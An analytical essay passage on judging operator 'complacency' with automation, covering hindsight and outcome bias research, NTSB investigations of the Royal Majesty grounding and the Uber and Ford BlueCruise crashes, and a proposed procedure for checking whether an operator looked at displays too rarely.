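Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extended the criticism to their whole field. They do not discuss complacency or reply to the 2010 model, but their argument bears on any standard for monitoring. They distinguish work as imagined, how people assume a job is or should be done, from work as done. They argue that the two always differ because nobody can foresee every condition, and that systems function only because workers adapt. Human factors researchers have usually treated the resulting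 variability as a fault to remove, although few of the field's solutions would work without it.

One of their examples comes from an operating theatre. Staff had a new computer system for monitoring patients during heart surgery, but its standard display did not let them follow rapid changes in blood pressure. Before every operation they connected and labelled the sensors, set them to zero and rearranged the display into what they came to call the "normal" screen. A study that only counted how often staff looked at the display would have missed this setup work, which made the display useful to look at.

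In these terms, a normative model of sampling is a form of work as imagined. When an operator looks less often than the model prescribes, either the operator or the model may be wrong. Hollnagel and Dekker recommend finding out which by asking workers why it makes sense to them to work as they do and what obstacles they face. They want curiosity to replace judgment about how people should work.

However, they do not abandon standards altogether, since they also say that managers should keep the variability of work "within acceptable limits". For monitoring, this means somebody has to decide how little checking is too little. Their questions can improve that decision, because operators often know about costs that a modeller has left out. For example, an operator who looks at a display three times an hour when the model's optimal rate is seven is complacent by Moray's classification. The operator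 then explains that the display is behind a panel and that each look takes 50% longer than the modeller assumed. If the cost of a look rises in proportion, the optimal rate falls to about three looks an hour, which means the operator was eutactic.

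## How knowing the outcome changes judgments of inattention

Anyone who judges an operator after an accident already knows the outcome, which can distort their judgment in two ways. Hindsight bias is judging an event to have been more foreseeable once its outcome is known. Outcome bias is judging a decision to be worse because it turned out badly. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, illustrate the difference with a risky operation in which the patient dies. Hindsight bias leads an observer to exaggerate how foreseeable the death was, while outcome bias leads an observer to think less of the surgeon for operating, even if the death seems unforeseeable.

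### Hindsight bias

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff first demonstrated hindsight bias in his doctoral research. In *Hindsight bias*, he recalls the strong influence of Roberta Wohlstetter's history of the attack on Pearl Harbor, which described how people blamed the naval commander for missing signals that had been buried in noise.

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003, reprinted from 1975) reports three experiments with students in Israel. In the first, students read a 150-word description of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group did not learn how the event had ended. Each of the other four groups read an extra sentence that presented a different outcome as the true one, so three of these groups got a false ending.

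Among English-speaking students, those who did not know the ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who believed the British had won gave it 57%. In all 24 comparisons across the different events, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they thought it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

The ending also changed which facts seemed important. One sentence in the description said that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale, students who did not know the ending rated the sentence's importance at 4.3, compared with 5.8 for those who thought the British had won and 4.1 for those who thought the Gurkhas had won.

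In the second experiment, 80 students learned an outcome and tried to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates for that outcome were still 9.2 points too high on average. In the third, 94 students guessed how students who did not know the outcome had answered, and the average distortion was 8.7 points. An investigator who asks what a reasonable pilot would have expected has much the same task as the students in the third experiment.

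Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online record of replications, lists a successful one by Chen and colleagues in 2021, with 890 participants and an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. It also lists two failures, by Pinto in 2024 and by Seda and colleagues in 2025. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* reports that Chen and colleagues also replicated a related 1977 experiment, with 608 participants and an effect of 0.40. Researchers have found hindsight bias in many other settings, so it is probably real, but its size varies.

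### Outcome bias

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested whether outcomes affect judgments even when everyone agrees on the odds. In their first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decided on a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and extend his life but killed 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. The students had all the information the physician had, so the operation's outcome was no evidence of the decision's quality.

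A case in their second experiment is closer to a decision about monitoring. A woman has a 5% chance of having cancer, and she and her physician agree to treat it immediately only if the probability is at least 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers and give a false alarm in 20% of patients without cancer. A positive result would raise the probability to only about 17%, which is too low to justify treatment, so the X-ray is not worth its cost and risk.

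Participants rated the physicians on a scale from −30 to 30. The physician who skipped the X-ray received −1.0 if the woman turned out to be healthy and −9.3 if she had cancer, while the one who ordered it received 16.8 and 11.2, respectively. In a later experiment with the same case, the outcome hardly affected the ratings for skipping the X-ray (−10.5 and −11.0), but participants again much preferred the physician who ordered it. People may therefore fault an operator for skipping a check that was not worth making, whether or not anything went wrong.

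In the last experiment, 111 students imagined that another student was choosing between two decks of cards on behalf of both of them. A red card won each of them $20. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown mixture. In one version, the other student drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the half-red deck. Switching makes more sense after a black card than after a red one, so a student who lost both draws had made a better decision than one who won both. But when the other student won both draws, 13 participants became more willing to let that student choose again and one became less willing. When the other student lost both, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

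Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-operation cases with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. The outcome changed their ratings by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, a large effect.

Knowing the outcome also affects experts' judgments. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (Caplan, Posner and Cheney, 1991), 112 practising anaesthetists reviewed 21 cases in which something had gone wrong. The researchers had made a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Severity significantly affected the ratings of care in 15 of the 21 pairs. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was changed to permanent, and rose by 28 points when a permanent injury was changed to temporary.

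Some of this shift may have been reasonable, because a short case summary leaves things out. A reviewer might infer from a permanent injury that the anaesthetist had responded more slowly than the summary suggested. Doctors also do not always show the effect. In a survey about malpractice cases, changing the patient's outcome hardly affected how many physicians thought they would have made a referral.

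Hindsight bias and outcome bias can work separately. Blank and colleagues asked British and German volunteers about the decision to hold the 2012 Olympics in London. People who thought the Games had gone well rated the decision more highly, regardless of how foreseeable they thought the success had been. Quinn, Pezzo and colleagues (2018), in *Does Hindsight Bias Mediate Outcome Bias?*, described a social worker who did not report a child's broken arm as possible abuse. Participants rated that decision differently depending on whether the parents turned out to be abusive, and their estimates of how likely abuse had been did not explain the difference. An investigator who accepts that a failure was hard to foresee may therefore still judge the operator too harshly.

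None of these experiments tested accident investigators or asked people to judge how closely someone had monitored automation. The results make it likely that the same biases affect findings of complacency, but cannot show how much.

### How the biases can produce a finding of complacency

Hindsight bias can make a missed cue look more conspicuous than it was. Fischhoff quotes Wohlstetter's remark that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear". Suppose a caution light comes on 200 times a year and indicates a real fault once, so an operator who sees it has a 1 in 200 chance of finding a fault. An investigator who starts from the fault and works back to the light may wonder how anyone could have ignored it. Fischhoff compares such backward reasoning to solving a maze from the end, which hides the places where someone starting at the entrance could get lost.

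Hindsight can also raise the rate of checking that seems warranted. In Fischhoff's first experiment, learning of an outcome roughly doubled its perceived odds. If hindsight doubles an investigator's estimate of the failure rate, the warranted number of checks under the square-root rule rises by 41%. In the earlier example, the best interval would fall from one hour to 42 minutes. An operator who had checked every hour, as often as was warranted, would then appear to have checked too rarely.

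The distortion may be larger for rare failures. Fischhoff found that the less likely an outcome had seemed, the more its odds rose when people were told it had happened, though even the least likely outcome in his study had started at about 6%. An investigator who overestimated the failure rate tenfold would judge the best rate of checking to be about three times as high as it was. The investigator may also use the harm from this accident in the calculation instead of the average harm from an unnoticed failure.

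An accident can be good evidence that a system fails more often than anyone had thought. That is a reason to check it more often in future, but the operator did not have this evidence at the time.

Investigators rarely examine operators who looked just as seldom but had no accident. As Baron and Hershey observe, people do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into decisions that turn out well. Suppose 1,000 operators each look at a display three times an hour. In one year, 20 of them face a failure that is visible for six minutes, and about 15 miss it. Investigators who examine those 15 will find that all of them looked only three times an hour, and may conclude that they were unusually careless, even though the other 985 looked just as often. If three looks an hour is too few, the whole workforce is undersampling, and the cause is probably the training, the workload or the display.

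### What one missed failure reveals

Judging by outcomes is not always a bias, because an outcome can be evidence about things the decision maker knew and the judge does not, as Baron and Hershey accepted in 1988. In 1992 they criticised research on judgment by outcomes for failing to establish that such judgment is biased. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that their criticism relied on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent. The plain form of this fallacy would be to conclude that an operator who missed a failure was careless because careless operators miss failures.

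The conclusion does not follow, although a miss is still some evidence of undersampling.

Suppose 20 of 100 operators undersample and miss 80% of failures, while the other 80 sample optimally and miss 50%. If each operator faces one failure, 16 of the undersamplers and 40 of the optimal samplers will miss it. Only 16 of the 56 who miss it were undersampling, so a miss raises the probability that an operator was undersampling from 20% to about 29%. An investigator who called all 56 complacent would be wrong about 40 of them and would overlook the four undersamplers who caught the failure.

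The table shows how the result changes with the other two figures, if undersamplers still miss 80% of failures.

| Failures missed by an optimal sampler | Probability of undersampling after one miss, if 5% of operators undersample | If 20% undersample | If 50% undersample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8% | 29% | 62% |
| 20% | 17% | 50% | 80% |
| 5% | 46% | 80% | 94% |
| 1% | 81% | 95% | 99% |

A miss is strong evidence that an operator undersamples when a good monitor would almost never have missed the failure, such as a fault that stays visible for an hour on a display that operators should check every few minutes. If good monitors miss half of all failures, one miss would raise the probability that the operator undersamples from 20% to only 33%, even if undersamplers missed every failure.

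With the original figures, an operator who missed three failures in a row would have about an even chance of being an undersampler, if the misses were independent. But a hard-to-read display could cause all three misses, and then the second and third would add little evidence of undersampling.

This calculation is a sound defence of using outcomes as evidence, but hindsight bias can distort its inputs. If an investigator decides in hindsight that a good monitor would have missed the failure only 5% of the time, rather than 50%, the result rises from 29% to 80%. The share of operators who undersample is also hard to estimate without examining people who had no accident.

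Once an investigator knows that an operator missed a problem, the severity of the accident often adds no evidence about how well the operator was monitoring. Suppose two crews overlook the same loss of altitude for the same length of time, one over the sea and the other over a hill. The second crew crashes, but its monitoring was no worse. Severity is evidence about monitoring only when it depends on how the operator monitored, as it does when damage builds up until somebody looks. Even then, an investigator who knows how long the failure went unnoticed has little reason to consider the damage as well.

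### Reducing the biases

Telling people to ignore the outcome does not work well. In Fischhoff's second experiment, this instruction reduced the average distortion only from 10.8 points to 9.2, a difference that was not statistically significant. Warnings about hindsight bias also seem to have little effect.

Even people who agree that outcomes should not count are influenced by them. Baron and Hershey asked eight students about this after the first experiment. Seven said that outcomes should not affect their ratings, but those seven had still rated successful decisions more highly. Four of the eight wrongly believed that they had ignored the outcomes. In the replication by Aiyer and colleagues, the effect among people who said that outcomes should not count was still 0.64 standard deviations.

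A more promising method is to have people consider how things could have turned out differently. In 1977, Paul Slovic and Fischhoff found that hindsight bias shrank, but did not disappear, when people considered how they would have explained the opposite result. Hal Arkes and colleagues reported in 1988 that neuropsychologists showed less hindsight bias about a diagnosis if they first gave a reason why each possible diagnosis might be right. But Lawrence Sanna and colleagues found in 2002 that people who struggled to list many other ways an event could have ended saw the actual ending as more inevitable.

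Judging the same conduct with both a good and a bad outcome may reduce outcome bias. The students in Baron and Hershey's experiment saw each case once with each outcome, and they gave both versions the same rating 46% of the time. Many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. The effects were larger in the replication, where each person saw only one outcome. This is weak evidence, because the two experiments also differed in other ways and their effect sizes are not directly comparable. An investigator could ask whether the same pattern of looks would have seemed inadequate on a flight that landed safely.

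Baron and Hershey recommend reanalysing a bad outcome from the decision maker's point of view at the time. This is the right aim, but Fischhoff's second and third experiments suggest that people do it poorly when they rely only on memory and imagination. A written record of what the operator could see, including the cues that turned out not to matter, would give them more evidence to use.

The surest way to prevent an outcome from influencing reviewers is not to tell them about it. Caplan and colleagues could have given the anaesthetists the cases without saying whether the injury was permanent. An accident file could likewise omit the number of deaths when experts judge the crew's monitoring. The experts would still know that something had gone wrong, because otherwise nobody would have asked for their opinion.

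## What accident reports say when they cite complacency

Official investigators know how an accident ended before they begin, but they sometimes also have a record of where the operator was looking. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has cited poor monitoring of automation in the grounding of a cruise ship, a fatal crash of a self-driving test car and two fatal crashes of cars with driver assistance. Federal regulations define its investigations as fact-finding rather than a search for fault, and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. But the NTSB has to name a probable cause, and readers can easily read that as blaming the operator.

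### The Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, on its way from Bermuda to Boston. It was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), none of the 1,509 people on board was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

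The day before, about 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda, the antenna cable of its GPS receiver came loose, and the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. The NTSB explained in a letter about the accident that the autopilot was not programmed to detect the switch, so it stopped correcting for wind and current. Over the next 34 hours or so, the ship drifted off its track by an average of half a mile an hour.

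Several safeguards could have revealed the error. The autopilot compared the position it received with its own dead reckoning and, according to the NTSB, would sound a loud alarm if the two were more than 200 metres apart. But once the GPS receiver was dead reckoning too, the two positions agreed because they contained the same error. The ship also had a receiver for Loran-C, a land-based radio navigation system, but the NTSB noted that the autopilot was not set up to compare the two receivers. According to Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II*, nobody had reset the depth alarm from zero to three metres when the ship left Bermuda, so it gave no warning as the ship crossed earlier shoals.

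There is no record of where the officers looked, but one would probably not show that they neglected the position display. They regularly checked the ship's position on the GPS, and checking it more often would not have revealed the error, because every reading contained it. Comparing the GPS position with an independent source, Loran-C, once in each four-hour watch would have given them about eight chances to notice a gap that grew by about two miles each time. A grounding can cost millions and the comparison takes perhaps a minute, so it would be worth making under almost any sampling model. The officers therefore undersampled Loran-C, even if they checked the GPS position often enough.

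In Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal*, the last warning comes from the lookout, who reports "blue and white water dead ahead". The second officer acknowledges the report but does nothing. This warning had nothing to do with sampling, because the officer received the information without having to look for it.

The NTSB's statement of probable cause cited the watch officers' "over-reliance" on the bridge's automated features, as well as poor training and design, but not complacency. In its letters, the NTSB linked the officers' performance to "error-inducing deficiencies" in the bridge system and criticised international standards for training and equipment. Professional Mariner objected that the NTSB emphasised automation and almost left out basic seamanship. *On Your Watch* (2002), by Dekker and Margareta Lützhöft, by contrast, treated the grounding as a gradual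 breakdown between people and machines. It describes a pattern in which a small event starts a series of misunderstandings, and the gap between where people think they are and where the machine has taken them grows unnoticed.

Both readings are compatible with undersampling. A seaman can fault the officers for trusting one instrument, and a designer can fault a bridge that made one instrument look like several. Calling the problem "over-reliance" does not help anyone choose between better habits and better equipment, but identifying the comparisons that nobody made does suggest specific improvements to both.

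### The Uber test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. A camera was filming the operator, who sat in the driver's seat to take over if the automation failed. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) therefore contains much better evidence of the operator's monitoring than investigators usually have.

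While the car was moving on public roads, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds. In about the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times, seven times for at least three seconds. She last looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it.

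Records from the content provider showed that the operator's account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been paying attention to the tablet that operators used to communicate with the automation. The tablet's log showed that she had not used it for the last 19 minutes.

Uber's procedures required operators to monitor the road and the automation, keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake, and stay off their phones. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or lessen the impact, but it made no finding on how often the operator should have looked at the road.

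A rough calculation shows whether a sampling model would lead to the same conclusion. The operator would have had a clear view of the pedestrian for at least 5.6 seconds. If a driver needs 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes firmly (at 0.8 g), stopping from 45 miles an hour requires seeing the hazard at least 2.8 seconds before impact. The operator would therefore have had 2.8 seconds in which to look at the road and still stop in time. A driver who looks away for five seconds misses that whole period if the hazard appears during the first 2.2 seconds of looking away.

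Suppose that a hazard like this, which the automation would not handle, occurs once in 100 hours of driving, and that missing it does $10 million of harm. Each five-second look away then has an expected cost of about $60, or about 60 cents if such hazards are 100 times rarer. Five seconds of a person's time is worth about three cents at $20 an hour, so looking away would be worthwhile only if the automation left the operator to handle such a hazard less than about once in 200,000 hours. Nobody had reason to believe that of an experimental system, and operators told the investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks.

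The operator therefore undersampled on any plausible model. A fair model would allow for wandering attention and for glances at mirrors and the tablet, but would assign no value to watching a television show. The finding doesn't depend on the pedestrian's death, since the same video would have shown undersampling if the road had been empty.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's lack of "adequate mechanisms for addressing operators' automation complacency" as a contributing factor. The term here describes a known hazard of the work that an employer should manage, much as it should manage fatigue. Moray and Inagaki worried that calling operators complacent blames them, but the NTSB used the term here to criticise the organisation.

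Uber had made neglect both easier and more dangerous by cutting the crew of each test car from two people to one. In the autumn of 2017 it gave both jobs to one person, partly because the new tablet had made it simpler to record events. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people. A colleague in the car would probably have objected to the television show. Also, if two people each looked away 34% of the time, independently, both would be looking away only about 12% of the time.

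Uber could review videos of its operators but rarely did, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 it found 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed videos of the Tempe operator before the crash, although she had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. A random sample of the videos could have shown whether many operators looked away as much as she did.

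The automation was also designed to leave emergencies to the operator. It detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as one. When it predicted an imminent collision, with 1.2 seconds left, it suppressed braking and withheld any alert for one second. Uber had switched off the car's original emergency braking while its own system was driving. In a simulation by Volvo, the car's manufacturer, that braking avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her path, with no response from the driver. The operator's lapse would probably not have been fatal if Uber had left that braking on.

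The NTSB also gave a cause for the operator's distraction, calling it "a typical effect of automation complacency". The video shows that she looked away, but not why. She may have come to trust the car, or she may have been bored and expected nobody to check. The stream began a few minutes before the car reached a public road, so nothing the automation did on that trip led her to turn to the show. An attitude formed on earlier trips could explain it, as could a habit of breaking the phone rule. Dekker, Hollnagel and Woods could reasonably object to the NTSB's explanation, even though the undersampling is beyond reasonable doubt.

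### Two crashes with Ford's BlueCruise

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars hit stationary vehicles on American highways, and three people died. Both cars were using BlueCruise, which was steering and controlling their speed. BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain roads, but they must keep watching. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers both crashes. In each case, neither the driver nor the car braked or steered away.

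In San Antonio, a camera on the steering column recorded the driver's gaze for the last five seconds before the crash. He alternated between the windscreen and the central display, where he was following directions to a charging station. He looked at the display for 1 to 1.6 seconds at a time. The report gives his total time looking ahead as at most 0.4 seconds in one passage and about one second in another. The car had alerted him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, each time after he had looked away for at least five seconds. In all, he looked away for at least 14 of the last 34 seconds.

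Ford told drivers in its manual to keep their eyes on the road at all times, but the car alerted them only after they had looked away for five continuous seconds, and a glance ahead of just 0.2 seconds restarted the count. A driver could therefore look away for 4.9 seconds, glance up for 0.2 and keep repeating this, spending 96% of the time looking away without triggering an alert. In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the system classified the driver as attentive, with medium to high confidence.

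A driver may also miss a hazard in such short glances. The NTSB cited an experiment by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) in which people who viewed road scenes briefly missed 57% of hazards when only 1% of the scenes contained one. A simulator study by Horrey and Wickens (2007) comes closer to setting a limit on how long drivers can look away. Drivers who had looked inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds took about two seconds to respond to a hazard and crashed more often, while those who had looked for less than 1.1 seconds took about 1.5 seconds and did not crash. By that measure, each of the driver's last looks at the display was tolerable or borderline. The larger problem was how little time he spent looking at the road between them.

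Using the same braking assumptions as for Tempe, we can estimate how much time each driver had to notice the hazard before it was too late to stop.

| Crash | Clear view before impact | Needed to react and stop | Left for noticing the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, at 45 mph | 5.6 seconds | 2.8 seconds | 2.8 seconds |
| San Antonio, at 75 mph | 12 seconds | 3.6 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Philadelphia, at 71 mph | 5 seconds | 3.5 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
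| Philadelphia, at the 45 mph limit | 7.9 seconds | 2.8 seconds | 5 seconds |

The San Antonio driver had about eight seconds to see the stationary car, so a single five-second look away cannot explain why he missed it. He missed it because he looked away repeatedly and paid too little attention to the road in between. Undersampling is therefore very likely, though the evidence is less complete than for Tempe because most of those eight seconds came before the detailed gaze record begins. The earlier alert shows that he was looking away for much of that time, but nobody knows how well he watched the road immediately after it.

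The NTSB attributed the driver's disengagement to "overreliance on and complacency with the vehicle's automation". It defined overreliance as using an automated system without properly monitoring it, or in situations for which it was not designed. The first part of that definition equates overreliance with poor monitoring, so the NTSB's probable cause is circular where it describes the driver's distraction as "stemming from" overreliance.

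The explanation would be stronger if the driver had watched the road better when driving without automation, since people also look at navigation displays in ordinary cars. He had switched between manual and automated driving on the same trip, but the system recorded his gaze only while BlueCruise was engaged, so the investigators could not compare where he looked with and without it.

They also treated evidence that he understood BlueCruise's limitations as a sign of overreliance. It is unclear how much he could have understood about the limitation that mattered. Above 65 miles an hour, the car's cruise control was designed not to slow down for a vehicle that its sensors had never detected moving, and the manual did not mention this. Ford also told the NTSB that it would not expect the current generation of automatic emergency braking to respond in such conditions. A driver who had often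 felt the car slow down behind moving traffic might reasonably have expected it to stop for a stationary car too. He would then have underestimated the risk because of his experience with the car and because nobody had told him about the limitation.

Ford's reply depends on a narrow meaning of failure. *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* (Skores, 2026) quotes the company as noting that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". The system apparently did what its designers intended, but it still missed an event that the driver needed to handle. Calculating how often he should have looked requires knowing how often stationary vehicles block a lane, not how often the equipment breaks.

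Public figures are not enough to calculate that rate. Dnistran, in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*, gives Ford's total mileage, and The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* counts 32 reported crashes since 2021 in which Ford's automation may have been engaged. Dividing the miles by the crashes gives about one crash per 31 million miles. But the two totals may cover different features and periods, the NTSB thinks such crash reports are probably incomplete, and attentive drivers prevent many crashes that the automation alone would not.

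The Philadelphia crash is a much weaker case for complacency. The driver had an estimated blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the legal standard for presuming impairment. Her car was travelling at about 72 miles an hour through a work zone with a limit of 45. The gaze record shows her looking towards the windscreen for all of the last five seconds, which would be perfect monitoring by a simple count of looks. However, Ford's system could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object held in front of it, and an image from two seconds before the crash shows her holding what appears to be a phone.

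The NTSB inferred complacency from the way the driver had probably held the phone and from one earlier alert. It had not interviewed her and did not know how familiar she was with BlueCruise. Alcohol, speed and the phone could explain why she failed to respond, whatever her attitude to automation. Speed alone cut the time she had to notice the stationary cars from about five seconds to 1.5, and another car may have blocked her view for part of that time.

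The investigators aimed many of their recommendations at people other than drivers. They recommended that Ford's system detect many short distractions over a longer period, and that regulators require monitoring systems that minimise disengagement, "automation complacency" and misuse. The Wall Street Journal reported that Ford documents from 2018 and 2019 showed that some drivers stopped paying attention to the road during BlueCruise's development. Ford told the newspaper that it had improved the displays and alerts before releasing the system.

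### Counting complacency across accidents

Researchers sometimes combine many such reports to find the most common problems. In *Flight Deck Automation Issues*, Funk, Lyall and colleagues (1999) compiled suspected problems with cockpit automation and looked for evidence of each in accident reports, incident studies, experiments and expert opinion. They found complacency among the five leading factors in automation-related aviation accidents. Later writers cite this as evidence that complacency is a serious danger.

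Such a count depends on the rule for deciding whether an accident involved complacency, and different rules give very different totals for the four accidents above.

| Rule for counting an accident | Accidents that qualify |
|---|---|
| The statement of probable cause and contributing factors contains "complacency" | 1 (Tempe) |
| The statement contains "complacency" or "overreliance" | 4 |
| A rough calculation indicates undersampling | 3 (all but Philadelphia) |
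| The investigators calculated how often the operator should have looked and found a shortfall | 0 |

Researchers who code reports usually have to accept the investigators' judgment, because they have no eye-movement data of their own. If investigators infer complacency whenever a crew misses a failure, the number of reports citing complacency shows only how many crews missed failures. Having two people code each report would not solve this, because even perfect agreement would show only that they read the reports the same way.

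Even a modest rate of wrong labels can greatly change how many operators undersampled for a given number of complacency citations. Suppose investigators cite complacency in 30 of 100 accidents and recognise 90% of the cases in which the operator undersampled. If they never apply the label wrongly, about 33 of the 100 operators undersampled. If they apply it to 10% of the operators who monitored adequately, the true figure is 25. If they apply it to 20% of them, the figure is about 14, and at 30% the same total could arise with no undersampling. Hindsight and outcome bias would tend to increase wrong labels.

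Whether complacency ranks among the leading factors also depends on how finely researchers divide the other categories. Researchers who count distraction, over-reliance and inadequate monitoring as complacency will rank it near the top, while those who count them separately, as Jones and Endsley did with distraction and over-reliance, may rank it much lower even if both groups agree about what happened in every accident.

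An accident count also leaves out the flights that landed safely. If pilots undersample on 30% of all flights and investigators correctly find undersampling in 30% of accidents, undersampling has not made accidents any more likely. If pilots undersample on only 3% of flights, the same finding would mean that a flight with undersampling is about 14 times as likely to end in an accident as one without it. Researchers need to know how pilots monitor on ordinary flights to tell which is the case.

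Such counts can still be useful. Funk and colleagues' result shows that missed or unchecked automation was a recurring concern in aviation, which gives researchers a reason to examine those accidents more closely. If the same people applied the same rule for many years, a rise in the total could also be an early sign of trouble with new equipment, though it could equally mean that investigators had started using the word "complacency" more often.

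## How an investigator could test a claim of complacency

None of the investigators of those four accidents calculated how often the operator should have looked. An investigator can often do this at least roughly, but people on different sides of the complacency dispute would also want other things from an investigation.

### What each position asks for

In Moray and Inagaki's view, an investigator should compare how often the operator checked with how often the failure rate and the costs warranted checking. Without both figures, the investigator should not write that the operator was complacent.

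Dekker would drop the word "complacency" and reconstruct the situation as the operator experienced it. The investigator draws up a timeline of what the operator could see and hear, what they were trying to do and what else was happening, leaving out anything people learned only afterwards. The aim is to understand why the operator's actions made sense to them at the time.

An investigator can make almost any conduct seem sensible in hindsight, so a reconstruction needs a test. One test is to give the operator's colleagues who don't know about the accident the same displays, tasks and fault in a simulator. If eight out of ten also miss the fault, the situation probably explains the miss. If only one does, the investigator should look for something particular to this operator, such as illness, poor training or a habit of skipping checks.

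Parasuraman and Manzey found that practice did not overcome complacency, so an employer who asks someone to supervise reliable automation while doing other work should expect that person to miss some failures. The investigator would ask whether anyone had estimated how many failures operators would miss, and what was supposed to catch those failures.

Innes-Jones (2012), in *Complacency as a Causal Factor in Accidents*, proposed asking whether someone misperceived a risk or knowingly tolerated it, instead of calling them complacent. Misperception can include underestimating the harm a failure would cause or overestimating one's own ability to handle it. Citing Hunter's studies of pilots, Innes-Jones considers misperception more important than tolerance.

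Experience can make misperception worse. Innes-Jones cites a 2008 study by Dillon and Tinsley, in which managers who had been through a near miss saw less risk and made riskier decisions than managers who had not. Safeguards can have a similar effect, as when a worker with fall protection feels safe enough to take chances. Innes-Jones suggests disguising safeguards where possible, so that people do not relax. This seems unwise with automation, because operators who do not know what protects them cannot judge what they still need to check.

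"Misperception of risk" can be as empty a label as "complacency" if the only evidence for it is the accident. An investigator can gather other evidence by asking operators who have not heard about the accident how often they think the system fails and what happens when it does, then comparing their answers with the records.

### A procedure

An investigator could combine these approaches in seven steps:

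1. Establish what the equipment displayed, how conspicuous it was and how much effort it took to see.
2. Work out how long the failure was visible before it was too late to act.
3. Find out what failure rate the operator could have known from training, manuals, logs and experience.
4. List the tasks that competed for the operator's attention, and who had assigned them.
5. Calculate a range for the warranted rate of checking, using several estimates of what a miss costs.
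6. Measure the operator's actual rate from recordings.
7. Measure how often comparable operators check during normal work.

The calculation comes before the measurement so that nobody can adjust the costs to fit what the operator did. Ideally, the people who judge when the failure became visible do not know how the event ended.

If there are no recordings, the investigator cannot complete the sixth step and should report that the operator's rate of checking is unknown. The other steps may still show, for example, that the failure was visible for only 30 seconds on a page that nobody had reason to open.

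Investigators most often lack the figures for the seventh step, although some industries already collect suitable data. Aerossurance mentions a US National Business Aviation Association report that used recordings from business flights and found that pilots often did not comply with the required check of the flight controls before take-off. Investigators could use such figures to tell whether a crew that crashed after skipping the check had done something unusual. If many crews skip it, one crew's attitude is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

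### An invented case

Suppose an operator is supervising a water treatment plant where a controller adds chlorine automatically. Shortly after 2:00 one night, a valve sticks and the chlorine level begins to fall. By 2:30 under-treated water is leaving the plant, and the operator notices the problem at 2:34. The company has to tell a town to boil its water, and its internal report blames the operator's complacency.

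The investigator finds that the chlorine level is on a separate page, two clicks from the main screen. The main screen shows a green light whenever the controller is running, and there is no alarm for low chlorine. Operators from another company, who see only a recording of the chlorine level, recognise the fall at 2:10. So the failure was visible in the chlorine level for 20 minutes before it was too late to act.

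The operator had read the shift log, which records four similar failures in 8,000 hours, or one every 2,000 hours. Pump alarms, deliveries and paperwork interrupt the operators so often that they make their checks at irregular times. Each check takes 30 seconds, which costs 25 pence at £30 an hour.

The investigator can now use the earlier calculation for irregular checks to find the best checking rate. Four failures are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from one failure in about 800 hours to one in about 7,300, so the table gives a range as well as a best estimate.

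| Average cost of an unnoticed failure | Best number of checks per hour | Range, given the doubt about the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| £5,000 | 3.6 | 0 to 6 |
| £14,000 | 6.7 | 3 to 10 |
| £50,000 | 10.5 | 7 to 13 |
| £500,000 | 17.4 | 14 to 20 |

The computer's log shows that the operator opened the chlorine page about four times an hour that night. That rate was about right if an unnoticed failure costs £5,000, but far too low if it costs £50,000.

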